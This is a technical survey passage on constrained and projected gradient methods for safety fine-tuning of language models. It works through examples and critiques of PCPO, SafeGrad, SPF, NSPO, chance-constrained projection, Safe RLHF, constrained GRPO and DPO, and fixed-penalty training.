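If L = H, a projected step from a feasible start stays within the trust region. When c ≤ 0, the current weights satisfy the linearised constraint. Projecting a point onto a half-space never moves it further from any point already inside, as long as that distance is measured the same way as in the projection. The projected step is therefore no longer than the reward step, so sᵀHs ≤ s_RᵀHs_R = 2δ. For the same reason, the predicted reward can't fall.

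When the model is exactly at its limit and the reward step would exceed it, the two methods move in the same direction. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹a and t = aᵀH⁻¹a as before, both steps are multiples of H⁻¹(g − (r/t)a). The projected step is shorter by a factor of √(1 − r²/(qt)), which is 0.6 in the example, and it shrinks as the reward and cost gradients get closer to parallel. Stretching it to the edge of the trust region recovers the joint step.

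From an infeasible start, the projected step goes as far as the linearised constraint requires, even outside the trust region. In the example, it returns to the limit in one update, but at 2.6 times the permitted divergence and with a loss of 4.2 units of predicted reward. CPO takes two updates, which both stay inside the region and together lose 3.4 units. The developer could also shorten the projected step to fit the region. The shortened step, about (0.37, −0.93), leaves the cost 0.57 above the limit and loses 2.6 units of reward. CPO's recovery step leaves the cost slightly closer to the limit but loses 4 units.

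If a model refuses 87% of harmful requests and must refuse 90%, a single projected update needs a divergence of at least 0.004 nats per response, four times a limit of δ = 0.001. The linear prediction is less reliable at that distance, so the refusal rate could still be below 90% after the update.

### Which distance to use

The trust-region guarantee does not hold for Euclidean projection, because the reward step and the projection then use different measures of distance. In the earlier example, the model's behaviour is 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, with g = (1, 1) and δ = 0.005. The reward step is about (0.001, 0.0995). If the model is exactly at its cost limit and the cost gradient is (1, 0.5), Euclidean projection moves the step to about (−0.040, 0.079). The small change to the sensitive weight raises the divergence to 0.082 nats, sixteen times the trust-region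 limit δ.

Mixing the two measures can also make training stop too early. Yang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, PCPO with KL projection converges to points where g is a multiple of a, so no small step can raise reward without raising cost. With Euclidean projection, it converges instead to points where H⁻¹g is a multiple of a. For the same H, suppose a = (1, 1) and g = (100, 1). Then H⁻¹g equals a, so the projection cancels the whole reward step. But moving the weights in the direction (1, −1) would raise reward at a rate of 99 without changing the cost.

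In experiments, however, Yang and colleagues found that Euclidean projection satisfied the constraints better, while KL projection gave steadier improvements in reward. They suggest that KL projection does worse when H is badly estimated, since it moves the policy along H⁻¹a. H would be hard to estimate well for a language model, which favours Euclidean projection. The inconsistency between the two measures also disappears if the reward step is a plain gradient step, as it is in most descriptions of the language-model methods below.

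### PCPO's bounds and experiments

For an update from a feasible policy, PCPO has the same two bounds as CPO. If the policy already violates the limit, δ in both formulas becomes

δ + c²/(2aᵀH⁻¹a)

The added term is the smallest divergence that removes the predicted violation. In the example with c = 1.5, the sum is 1.625, and the actual step uses 1.305. Like CPO's, these bounds are too loose to help when each token is an action.

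The bound on reward also can't hold in general for an infeasible start. In a one-step problem γ is 0, so the bound would rule out any loss of reward. But if the harmful answers earn the most reward, a model that gives fewer of them must lose some reward. The proof reuses the argument for feasible policies, where the predicted reward can't fall, but the projected step from c = 1.5 shows that this fails when the policy starts outside the limit. The bound on cost doesn't have this problem.

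Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the circle and gathering tasks from the CPO experiments and on two traffic problems. In one, the policy had to control traffic lights without keeping any light red for too long, and in the other, it had to steer self-driving cars through a bottleneck without holding up human drivers for too long. They ran each method five times per task. On average, PCPO earned about 15% more reward than the best earlier methods, with 3.5 times less constraint violation. It was the only method that learned to satisfy the constraint on every task. In the simplest circle task, it violated the constraint 66 times less than CPO at the same reward.

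Some of this advantage probably arises because PCPO can leave the trust region when it recovers from a violation, while CPO can't. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of at most 64 units, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

Like CPO, PCPO requires products with H⁻¹, so it has the same computational obstacles. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) criticise both methods for this and for using linear and quadratic approximations without bounding the resulting error. Their method, CUP, also improves reward first and then projects, but it does both with ordinary gradient-based optimisers, which would suit a language model better. CUP's theory would not suit one, because with the usual way of estimating advantages, its error term grows with the number of states, and if each token is an action,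 every possible beginning of a response is a separate state.

### Removing only the harmful part of an update

Many language-model methods apply the projection to the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Most were designed for a provider that fine-tunes a model on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The provider has a small set of trusted safety examples and wants the model to learn each customer's task without learning to help people cause harm.

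Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every step, g_user for the loss on the customer's data and g_align for a loss on the safety examples. If g_user·g_align is negative, a step that reduces the task loss will increase the safety loss. The algorithm then replaces the task gradient with

g′ = g_user − (g_user·g_align/‖g_align‖²) · g_align

and updates the weights along g′ + ρ·g_align, where ρ is normally 1. If the gradients don't conflict, g′ is the original task gradient.

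The first part is PCPO's Euclidean projection for a model that is exactly at its limit. SafeGrad has no stated limit, so it treats every predicted increase in the safety loss as a violation, even if the model has plenty of safety to spare. The second part then lowers the safety loss. In the two-weight example, the projection turns the reward direction (3, 4) into (3, 0), and adding the safety direction (0, −1) gives (3, −1). A joint update with 0.2 to spare would have let the cost rise.

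The safety loss is KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over the prompts in the safety set. Its gradient is zero at the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference, so the first update is unprotected. Once the model has drifted, the gradient points in the direction that increases the drift fastest. SafeGrad therefore acts like a soft limit on divergence on the safety prompts, although the developer never sets a value for that limit in nats.

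The conflict between the two gradients is small at any one step. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 when all the training data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the projection shortens the task gradient by only about 0.1%. The projection can still matter because the harmful component points in a similar direction at every step and accumulates. The figure for harmless data is inconsistent with *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, which found mostly negative similarities even for maths and code.

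In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to be classified by sentiment, and used 100 safety examples. They used an automated classifier to assess the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. When 25% of the training data was harmful, the classifier marked 53.8% of answers as unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5% when the safety examples were mixed into the training data. With SafeGrad, it marked 4.2% as unsafe, and task accuracy was almost unchanged at 93.9%.

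The choice of safety loss explains part of this result. With only 10 safety examples, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with an ordinary loss on the safe answers. The weighting may also matter, because SafeGrad gives the safety gradient full weight at every step, whereas the mixed dataset contained only one safety example for every ten others. The main comparisons don't include the KL loss without the projection, so it is unclear how much the projection contributes. The full method used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

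Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, modify both gradients. When the reward and safety directions conflict, their method removes from each the component that opposes the other, then adds the results, weighted so that neither dominates. In the two-weight example, the reward direction becomes (3, 0) and the safety direction becomes (0.48, −0.36). Scaled to unit length, they add up to (1.8, −0.6), which in this example is also SafeGrad's direction for ρ = 1.

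Any positive combination of the two modified directions makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with both original directions. Hao and colleagues prove that, for smooth objectives, exact gradients and a small enough fixed step, every update with conflicting gradients raises the reward and lowers the risk. PCPO's predictions ignore curvature, so they don't guarantee this for a step of finite size. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, though, both modified directions are zero and no such improvement is possible.

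Hao and colleagues tested the method on emergency braking and four other control problems. In the braking task, it stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated, and its reward averaged 1.05% below the optimum. If applied to refusals, the method would keep lowering the failure rate after it had reached the developer's 10% limit. A developer willing to give up some refusals for more helpfulness would lose reward unnecessarily and might also get more over-refusal.

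### Removing every component along the safety directions

A half-space projection, like those in PCPO and SafeGrad, removes a component only if it is harmful. A subspace projection removes everything along a set of directions, whether it is harmful or helpful. The method in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), combines the two. It uses a half-space test to decide whether to act, and then projects out a whole subspace. Each step works as follows:

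1. Compute the task gradient from a batch of training data, and a safety gradient from a single refused request, "How can I bypass safety checks?".
2. If the two gradients don't conflict, use the task gradient unchanged.
3. If they do, arrange the safety gradient for each weight matrix as a matrix itself, and find its k strongest directions by singular value decomposition. Here k is about 10.
4. Remove from the task gradient everything that lies along those directions.

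For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the last step removes 40,960 of about 16.8 million dimensions, whereas SafeGrad removes one dimension from the whole model.

Removing more of the task gradient doesn't always make a step safer. Suppose the safety gradient has a component of 2 along one direction and 1 along another, while the task gradient has 1 and −3. Their inner product is −1, so a step would increase the safety loss. If the method keeps only the strongest safety direction, it removes the task gradient's first component, which was helping to reduce the safety loss. The inner product becomes −3, so the predicted increase in safety loss is three times that of the original step. SafeGrad's projection would give (1.4, −2.8), with an inner product of zero.

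This example is fairly close to the measured values. Its strongest direction accounts for 80% of the safety gradient's squared length, and the ten strongest directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accounted for 85%. The task gradient can still reduce safety through the remaining 15%. The paper's theorem on the drift of the safety loss doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every update is orthogonal to the safety gradient and bounds only the error from curvature and sampling noise in the task gradient. A second theorem shows that removing k of r dimensions slows learning by a factor of at most about r/(r − k), or 1.002 in the case above. It assumes that the safety subspace is unrelated to the task gradient, but the paper's measurements show that the two tend to conflict.

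The empirical results are nevertheless strong. Ordinary fine-tuning for five epochs on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 95.5%, while SPF raised it only to 1.9%. After training on 7,473 maths problems, the model had an attack success rate of 7.6% and an accuracy of 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.0% and 84.7% with SPF.

In some cases SPF made the model much safer than before training. For Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on maths with SPF reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 1.8%. This may be because SPF removes the components of an update that conflict with safety but keeps those that improve it. However, the attack success rate doesn't measure over-refusal.

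The SPF and SafeGrad algorithms subtract the projected gradient directly, but their experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. If the safety gradient is (1, 1), the projected task gradient (1, −1) is orthogonal to it. If the optimiser halves the first component, the result is (0.5, −1), which conflicts with safety again. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to project the optimiser's final step instead of the gradient.

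### Protecting general abilities while training for safety

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* presents a method (NSPO) that reverses the roles of the two objectives. It uses GRPO to make the model safer and a projection to protect maths, coding and other general abilities. This suits a developer whose model no longer refuses enough harmful requests and who wants to restore those refusals without making the model less capable.

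Before training, the developer runs general text through the model and records the inputs to each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer gives exactly the same outputs for those inputs. NSPO finds the directions in which the recorded inputs have almost no component, and projects every safety gradient onto them. If every layer's outputs stay the same for the recorded text, so do the model's final predictions for it. Unlike the guarantee from a gradient-based projection, this one doesn't depend on small steps.

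In practice it is only approximate, because the recorded text has far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so the inputs usually use every direction at least slightly. NSPO therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in KKᵀ is below 0.0005. A higher threshold leaves more room for safety training but protects general abilities less.

The paper proves that a small enough step along the projected gradient never makes the safety objective worse, but the step may improve it very little if most of the safety gradient lies in the protected directions. NSPO drops the KL penalty because it would pull the policy back towards the less safe reference model. The projection limits changes only for inputs like the recorded ones, so responses to harmful prompts can move any distance from the reference. This lets the method add refusals, but nothing in it limits over-refusal.

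The paper evaluates NSPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with seven safety benchmarks and seven general ones. It reports that NSPO achieves better safety than existing methods with almost no loss of general ability, using 40% of the safety data in PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Projection with a chance constraint

SafeGrad and SPF have no explicit limit on how much safety the model may lose. Entesari and Fazlyab add one by projecting onto the smoothed chance constraint described earlier, where Δ_i is the fall in the log-probability of stored safe response i. In their main experiments the constraint is G(θ) ≤ 0, with

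G(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i max(1 + 10(Δ_i − 0.1), 0) − 0.05

With these settings, the constraint is simpler than it looks. The expression 1 + 10(Δ_i − 0.1) equals 10Δ_i, so the constraint becomes

(1/n) Σ_i max(Δ_i, 0) ≤ 0.005

This limits the average of the rectified losses. By Markov's inequality, it guarantees that at most 5% of the examples lose more than 0.1. But every example whose safe response has become less likely has the same weight in the gradient, whether it has lost 0.01 or 1. A steeper slope would bring the constraint closer to a count of failures. With a slope of 20 instead of 10, for instance, losses below 0.05 would not count toward the constraint.

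Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential version, which replaces each term with exp(β(Δ_i − τ)) and concentrates on the worst examples. It corresponds to a limit on entropic risk, a standard measure in finance that gives large losses extra weight. This version needs a higher slope β. With a slope of 10 and the same thresholds, each term is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 for the reference model, which violates the 0.05 limit. The reference model satisfies the limit only if the slope is about 30 or more.

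#### The update

At each step the algorithm estimates the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, ∇ℒ, from a batch of training data, and estimates G and ∇G from a batch of safety examples. It then looks for the direction d closest to −∇ℒ that satisfies

∇Gᵀd ≤ −κG

If −∇ℒ satisfies this condition, the update is ordinary fine-tuning. Otherwise

d = −∇ℒ − λ∇G, where λ = (κG − ∇Gᵀ∇ℒ)/‖∇G‖²

The condition comes from control theory, where engineers use it to keep a system inside a safe set. When G is negative, the constraint still has slack and G may rise. When G is zero, it may not rise, and when G is positive, it has to fall.

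The parameter κ controls how much of the slack one update can use. With a learning rate of η, the weights change by ηd, so the predicted change in G is at most −ηκG. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ = 1/η, which lets a single update use all the slack or, if the constraint is already violated, requires it to remove the whole violation. The update is then PCPO's Euclidean projection applied to a plain gradient step. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.2 gives the gradient step (0.6, 0.8) and the projected step (0.6, 0.2), as before. With κ = 0.1/η, each update could use only a tenth of the slack, which would leave more room for error.

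The method has no KL trust region. The learning rate limits the ordinary part of the step, but the correction can be large. Removing a violation of 0.5 when ‖∇G‖ is 0.1 requires moving the weights by at least 5, however much that changes the model's other behaviour.

Training is guaranteed to stay in the safe set if G and ∇G are exact and the steps are infinitely small. Small batches weaken this guarantee considerably. If 5% of the safety examples have deteriorated badly, a batch of ten will contain none of them about 60% of the time, and the algorithm may then make no correction. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the estimate of G so the correction starts before the model reaches the limit. This reduces violations but doesn't restore the guarantee.

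#### The experiments

Entesari and Fazlyab first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, and this aligned checkpoint became the reference for the constraint. They then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on one of three tasks: sentiment classification, news classification or GSM8K (primary-school maths problems). Up to half the examples in this second stage were harmful requests with harmful answers. The constraint used the same 5,000 safe answers as the first stage.

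To measure harm, they generated answers to 700 other harmful prompts and counted the answers that a moderation model gave a harm probability above 0.4. The table shows the results for GSM8K when half the data was harmful. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, followed by accuracy on 200 maths problems. The fine-tuned results are averages of three runs.

| Model or method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
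|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% / 28.0% | 43.4% / 38.0% | 55.3% / 18.5% |
| Aligned checkpoint | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6% / 65.5% | 71.0% / 25.8% | 89.5% / 33.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
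| Chance-constrained | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The chance-constrained method kept harm close to the level of the aligned checkpoint on all three models. Among the methods that did so, it also let the models learn the most maths. SafeLoRA, which projects the finished weight update onto a subspace meant to be safe, prevented the harm but also blocked most of the learning. SaLoRA computes its safety directions once, before fine-tuning, and removes them from every gradient. It gave no protection in this test, which fits Springer and colleagues' argument that training drifts into sensitive directions that a fixed projection misses.

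SafeGrad does much worse here than in its own paper, but the two evaluations use different models, harm classifiers and amounts of harmful data. The starting level of harm also matters. On the sentiment task with 5% harmful data, SafeGrad raised Qwen-3.5-4B's share of harmful outputs only from the aligned checkpoint's 35.0% to 37.7%. With 50% harmful data, the share reached 44.5%. The chance-constrained method kept it between 31.1% and 34.0% as harmful data increased from 5% to 50%.

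On the two classification tasks, the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. For sentiment, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 95.7% with the constraint and 97.3% without it. But the original model already scored 91.5%, so there was little room for improvement. On maths, the constraint reduced accuracy much more. The constrained model scored 26.7%, less than half the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and slightly below the original model's 28.0%. The three runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

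The results don't show that a chance constraint controls the worst cases better than an average one, because none of the seven competing defences in the main comparison applied the same projection to a limit on the average. On both Qwen models, SafeLoRA had a lower 90th percentile of harm probability than the chance-constrained method on every task. This is less surprising because, with the settings used, the constraint limits a rectified average.

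The relative limit also preserved the aligned checkpoint's faults. The first training stage was supposed to make the models safer, but it raised Llama's share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. The constraint then kept the share near that level, at 79.4%. The final Qwen-3.5-9B model gave more harmful answers than the original and was worse at maths, even though the method worked as designed. A developer should therefore compare the checkpoint with the original model before using it as the reference.

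Entesari and Fazlyab also describe a faster variant that obtains the training and safety gradients in a single backward pass. It uses a Lagrange multiplier instead of the exact projection and loses part of the guarantee at each step.

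## Training with an adjustable penalty weight

Joint and projected updates apply the safety limit inside every step. Primal-dual training applies it over the whole run, by adjusting how heavily a harmful answer counts against the reward. Each round has two steps:

1. The algorithm improves the policy on r − λc, usually with a KL penalty as well, using a standard method such as PPO or GRPO.
2. It estimates the new policy's expected cost Ĉ from sampled responses and sets λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is the multiplier's step size.

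### Lag, overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, and this delay can make training swing back and forth. Suppose a harmful answer earns 2 more units of reward than a refusal, and each policy step changes the failure rate by 2 × (2 − λ) percentage points, so the reward and the penalty balance at λ = 2. The limit is 10%, and η = 50, so λ rises by 0.5 for every point above the limit. Training starts at the limit with λ = 1.

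| Update | Failure rate after the policy step | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 12% | 2 |
| 2 | 12% | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 3 |
| 4 | 8% | 2 |
| 5 | 8% | 1 |
| 6 | 10% | 1 |

After the first update λ has the right value, but the failure rate is still 12%, so λ keeps rising to 3. This is too high and pushes the failure rate down to 8%, with the model refusing more than the developer asked for. λ then falls too far, and after six updates the cycle starts again.

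A smaller η makes this worse. With η = 5, λ changes so slowly that the failure rate peaks at 16.4%, and each cycle lasts about 20 updates. If the algorithm updates λ using the cost measured before the policy step rather than after it, the swings initially grow by about 40% per update.

A KL penalty can damp the swings. If the reference model has a failure rate of 10% and the penalty moves the policy's failure rate a quarter of the way back to 10% at every step, the swings shrink by more than half every six updates.

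### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this scheme to language models. The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and trained it in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, annotators compared new responses, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on the comparisons, then trained the policy with PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current model and added prompts that had made it fail.

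When annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The multiplier rule differs slightly from the standard one:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĉ − d)

This keeps λ positive, but a small λ grows slowly. With α at 0.04, as in the later rounds, and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but from 0.1 to only 0.102. Dai and colleagues also estimate Ĉ with a moving average, which reduces noise but adds further delay.

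Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce very large updates. This division leaves the KL penalty with a constant weight of β/2 but reduces the reward's weight to 1/(1 + λ). The penalty's weight relative to the reward is therefore (β/2)(1 + λ), which, with the paper's β of 0.1, rises from 0.05 at λ = 0 to 0.25 at λ = 4. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so nothing directly limited the total divergence from Alpaca-7B.

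Human annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful on the evaluation prompts, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They also judged Beaver-v3 more helpful. The improvement came from the whole procedure, including new data and two rounds of attacks, so these results don't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

A more direct comparison replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more favoured one objective and harmed the other, and GPT-4 judged the models trained with weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than Safe RLHF overall. In a convex problem, however, a multiplier can't beat the best fixed weight, because the policy that is optimal under the limit is also optimal for r − λc with λ fixed at its final value. The best weight may have been between two of those tested, such as 2 and 5. A multiplier's practical advantage is that it can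 find a suitable weight in one run.

Safe RLHF's separation of reward from cost is still the usual starting point, but later methods have replaced most of its components. Pandit and colleagues' classifier addresses the cost model's misplaced zero point, and RePO stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. GRPO removes the value network that PPO trains. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the approach to models that take images. Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with a test after training that can provide one.

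### Constrained GRPO

GRPO's normalisation can weaken a multiplier. Han found an extreme case, in which λ cancelled completely because the reward and the penalty both depended on the same harm score. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule. For a group of responses to one prompt, let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of the reward and the cost, and σ_S that of the combined score r − λc. If GRPO standardises the combined score, the effective weights on the standardised reward and cost are

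σ_R/σ_S and λσ_C/σ_S

Suppose σ_R = 0.4, σ_C = 0.3, and the two scores are uncorrelated. With λ = 1, σ_S is 0.5, and the weights on reward and cost are 0.8 and 0.6. Raising λ to 4 increases σ_S to 1.26 and changes the weights to 0.32 and 0.95. The weight on cost rises by only 58% when λ quadruples, and it can never exceed 1. On ordinary prompts, where no response has any cost, the reward keeps a weight of 1 whatever the value of λ. In a mixed batch, a high λ therefore can't make safety count for more than the reward does on ordinary prompts.

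Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and the cost separately and then combines them. In the example, this keeps the reward's weight at 1 while the cost's weight, λ, rises from 1 to 4. In their experiments, Girgis and colleagues also rescale the weights on the reward and all the constraints to sum to one.

The method was tested on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model had to meet each of three constraints in 99% of scenes: avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The table shows results on real driving scenes.

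| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| GRPO, combined score standardised | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| GRPO, scores standardised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

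Separate standardisation improved the overall score, but no method met all three targets. On synthetic scenes designed to test recovery from errors, PPO with a multiplier scored slightly higher overall than Constrained GRPO (0.536 against 0.516).

The training curves fit the explanation above. With the combined score, the multiplier on the drivable-area constraint rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell towards zero, yet the car's progress kept improving for much of training. This is probably because all the responses in some groups scored the same on every constraint, so standardisation restored the reward to full strength in those groups. With separate standardisation, the policy responded to the multipliers much faster.

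In a gridworld test with two 1% limits, the combined score instead enforced the constraints too strongly, driving both violation rates almost to zero. Separate standardisation let the rates rise towards their limits. Girgis and colleagues also trained models to give short answers to primary-school maths problems, with accuracy as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly with separate standardisation and 73.1% with the combined score. PPO with a multiplier reached 89.1%.

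None of these experiments measured refusals. The best evidence on harmful requests is still Han's experiment with separate standardisation and calibrated scores.

Separate standardisation also changes what λ measures. If one response in a group of eight is harmful, its standardised cost is 2.6, but if four are harmful, each has a standardised cost of 1. Training therefore puts extra pressure on prompts where failures are rare. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the update doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. The limit can still hold, because the multiplier settles above zero only when the average cost equals the limit. However, another policy within the same limit might earn more reward.

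### Learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a reinforcement-learning loop. For a fixed λ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp((r − λc)/β), so its training loss can compare two responses using their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

Constrained DPO, which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, ranks the responses in each pair by a combined score, r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the current penalty weight. The algorithm trains the model on these preferences, estimates the model's expected cost and updates λ. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and no cost. The algorithm ranks the risky answer higher if λ is below 1 and the refusal higher if λ is above 1. If many pairs have a similar threshold, a small change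 in λ can reverse many preferences at once.

Primal-dual DPO, which Du, Kong and Srikant proposed in 2025, starts by training a model π_r on helpfulness preferences alone. The best policies with and without the penalty then satisfy

c(x,y) = (β/λ)·log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The extra term cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. The algorithm can therefore train π directly on harmlessness preferences, while π_r provides the information about reward. The formula requires λ > 0, but no penalty is needed if π_r already meets the limit.

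Training almost to completion before each change in λ reduces interference between the two updates, but repeating the training requires a lot of computation. Computing the multiplier before training avoids this repetition, as the next section explains.

### Why the final model may violate the limit

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out that Safe RLHF and both DPO methods lack a convergence guarantee for the last model of a run. Standard theory usually covers the average over all the models produced during training. In the six-update cycle above, the failure rate averages 10%, which satisfies the limit, but a developer who stops after the first or second update gets a model that fails 12% of the time.

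The developer could achieve the average by keeping all six models and choosing one at random for each request, though not by averaging their parameters. But storing every model from a long run is impractical.

#### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues reduce the oscillation by predicting the next change. In the simplest version, the multiplier update replaces the latest violation g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which assumes the violation will keep changing in the same direction.

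In the same example, the first policy step raises the failure rate from the limit to 2 points above it, so the update uses 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 points and raises λ from 1 to 3. The next policy step brings the failure rate back to the 10% limit, so the update uses 2 × 0 − 2 = −2 points, λ falls to 2, and training settles. It settles this quickly only because of the example's step sizes. With η ten times smaller, the swings shrink by about 5% per update.

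For their full method, which applies predictions to both the policy and the multipliers, Li and colleagues prove that

E_x[KL(π\*‖π_t)] + ‖λ\* − λ_t‖² ≤ K·ρ^(t−1)

where π\* and λ\* are the optimal policy and multipliers, K is a constant and ρ is between 0 and 1. The last model therefore converges to the optimum. But the optimum often lies exactly at the limit, so a model close to it can still be slightly over. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats is small enough to keep the failure rate within one percentage point of the optimal policy's.

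The theorem assumes that:

- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare,
- the rewards are bounded,
- the reference model gives every possible response at least some fixed probability p_min,
- the algorithm can solve for the best policy exactly at each step.

A neural network can't meet the last condition. Li and colleagues therefore extend the result to policies with trainable weights, but training these policies converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The neighbourhood's size depends on p_min and on errors in the updates. Ding counts 10^108 possible 30-token responses, so p_min can be at most 10^−108, and a bound that worsens as p_min shrinks could be meaningless.

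The extension also requires that some setting of the weights satisfy every constraint with a margin. There may be no such setting when the constraints include both a refusal floor and a limit on over-refusal. Li and colleagues prove that their weight updates match the exact policy updates only for tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every response to every prompt.

#### Evidence for optimistic updates

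Li and colleagues first compared the methods on a problem with one prompt and two responses. The optimistic method converged, while the ordinary one kept oscillating. The order of the updates may explain part of this difference. In a linear approximation near the solution, the ordinary method's errors grow by about 2% per round if both updates use the old values, but shrink by about 1.5% per round if the multiplier update uses the new policy's cost.

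Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and earned competitive reward, while ordinary training ended with worse safety. But they chose step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's, and the multiplier's step size was 12 to 50 times as large. The experiment therefore shows that optimistic updates tolerate large steps better, but not that they help at normal step sizes. They also used PPO with a prediction for the multiplier only, so the theorem doesn't cover the method they tested.

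*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves global convergence for two algorithms that learn from human feedback over continuing interactions, without a reward model, but they can still violate the constraints during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used in training to satisfy the constraints with high probability. This requirement matters if real users see the responses or the model can use real tools, but much less if the responses only go to a scorer.

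### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty avoids oscillations in λ because λ never changes. Pandit and colleagues train on

maximise E[r] − λ·max(E[c] − d, 0)

The penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the exact solution provably exceeds the limit by at most ε. This solution's reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit.

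If the solution exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalty would be greater than R_max, so its objective would be negative. The best policy within the limit has no penalty, so its objective would be higher if its expected reward is at least zero. This contradicts the assumption that the solution is optimal.

The proof relies on an unstated assumption that expected reward is non-negative, but learned rewards are often negative. Without this assumption, λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε. If rewards range from −5 to 5, for example, λ would have to be at least 1,000 to ensure that the failure rate exceeds the limit by at most one percentage point.

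Exact-penalty theory often allows a much smaller value. If the problem is convex in the policy and has an optimal multiplier λ\*, any fixed penalty above λ\* removes the violation completely. The developer doesn't know λ\* in advance but can bound it. An always-refusing policy has a failure rate 0.10 below a 10% limit, and no two policies can differ in reward by more than 10. Without a KL term, λ\* is therefore at most 10/0.10 = 100.

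These results apply to exact optimisation. In training, the penalty contributes a gradient only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. With λ = 5 in the earlier example, the failure rate rises by 4 percentage points per step when the penalty is off and falls by 6 when it is on, so from 10% it goes to 14%, 8%, 12%, 6% and back to 10%. Dividing the policy's step size by ten keeps the failure rate within 0.4 points of the limit, so these swings are easier to control than those from an adjustable multiplier.

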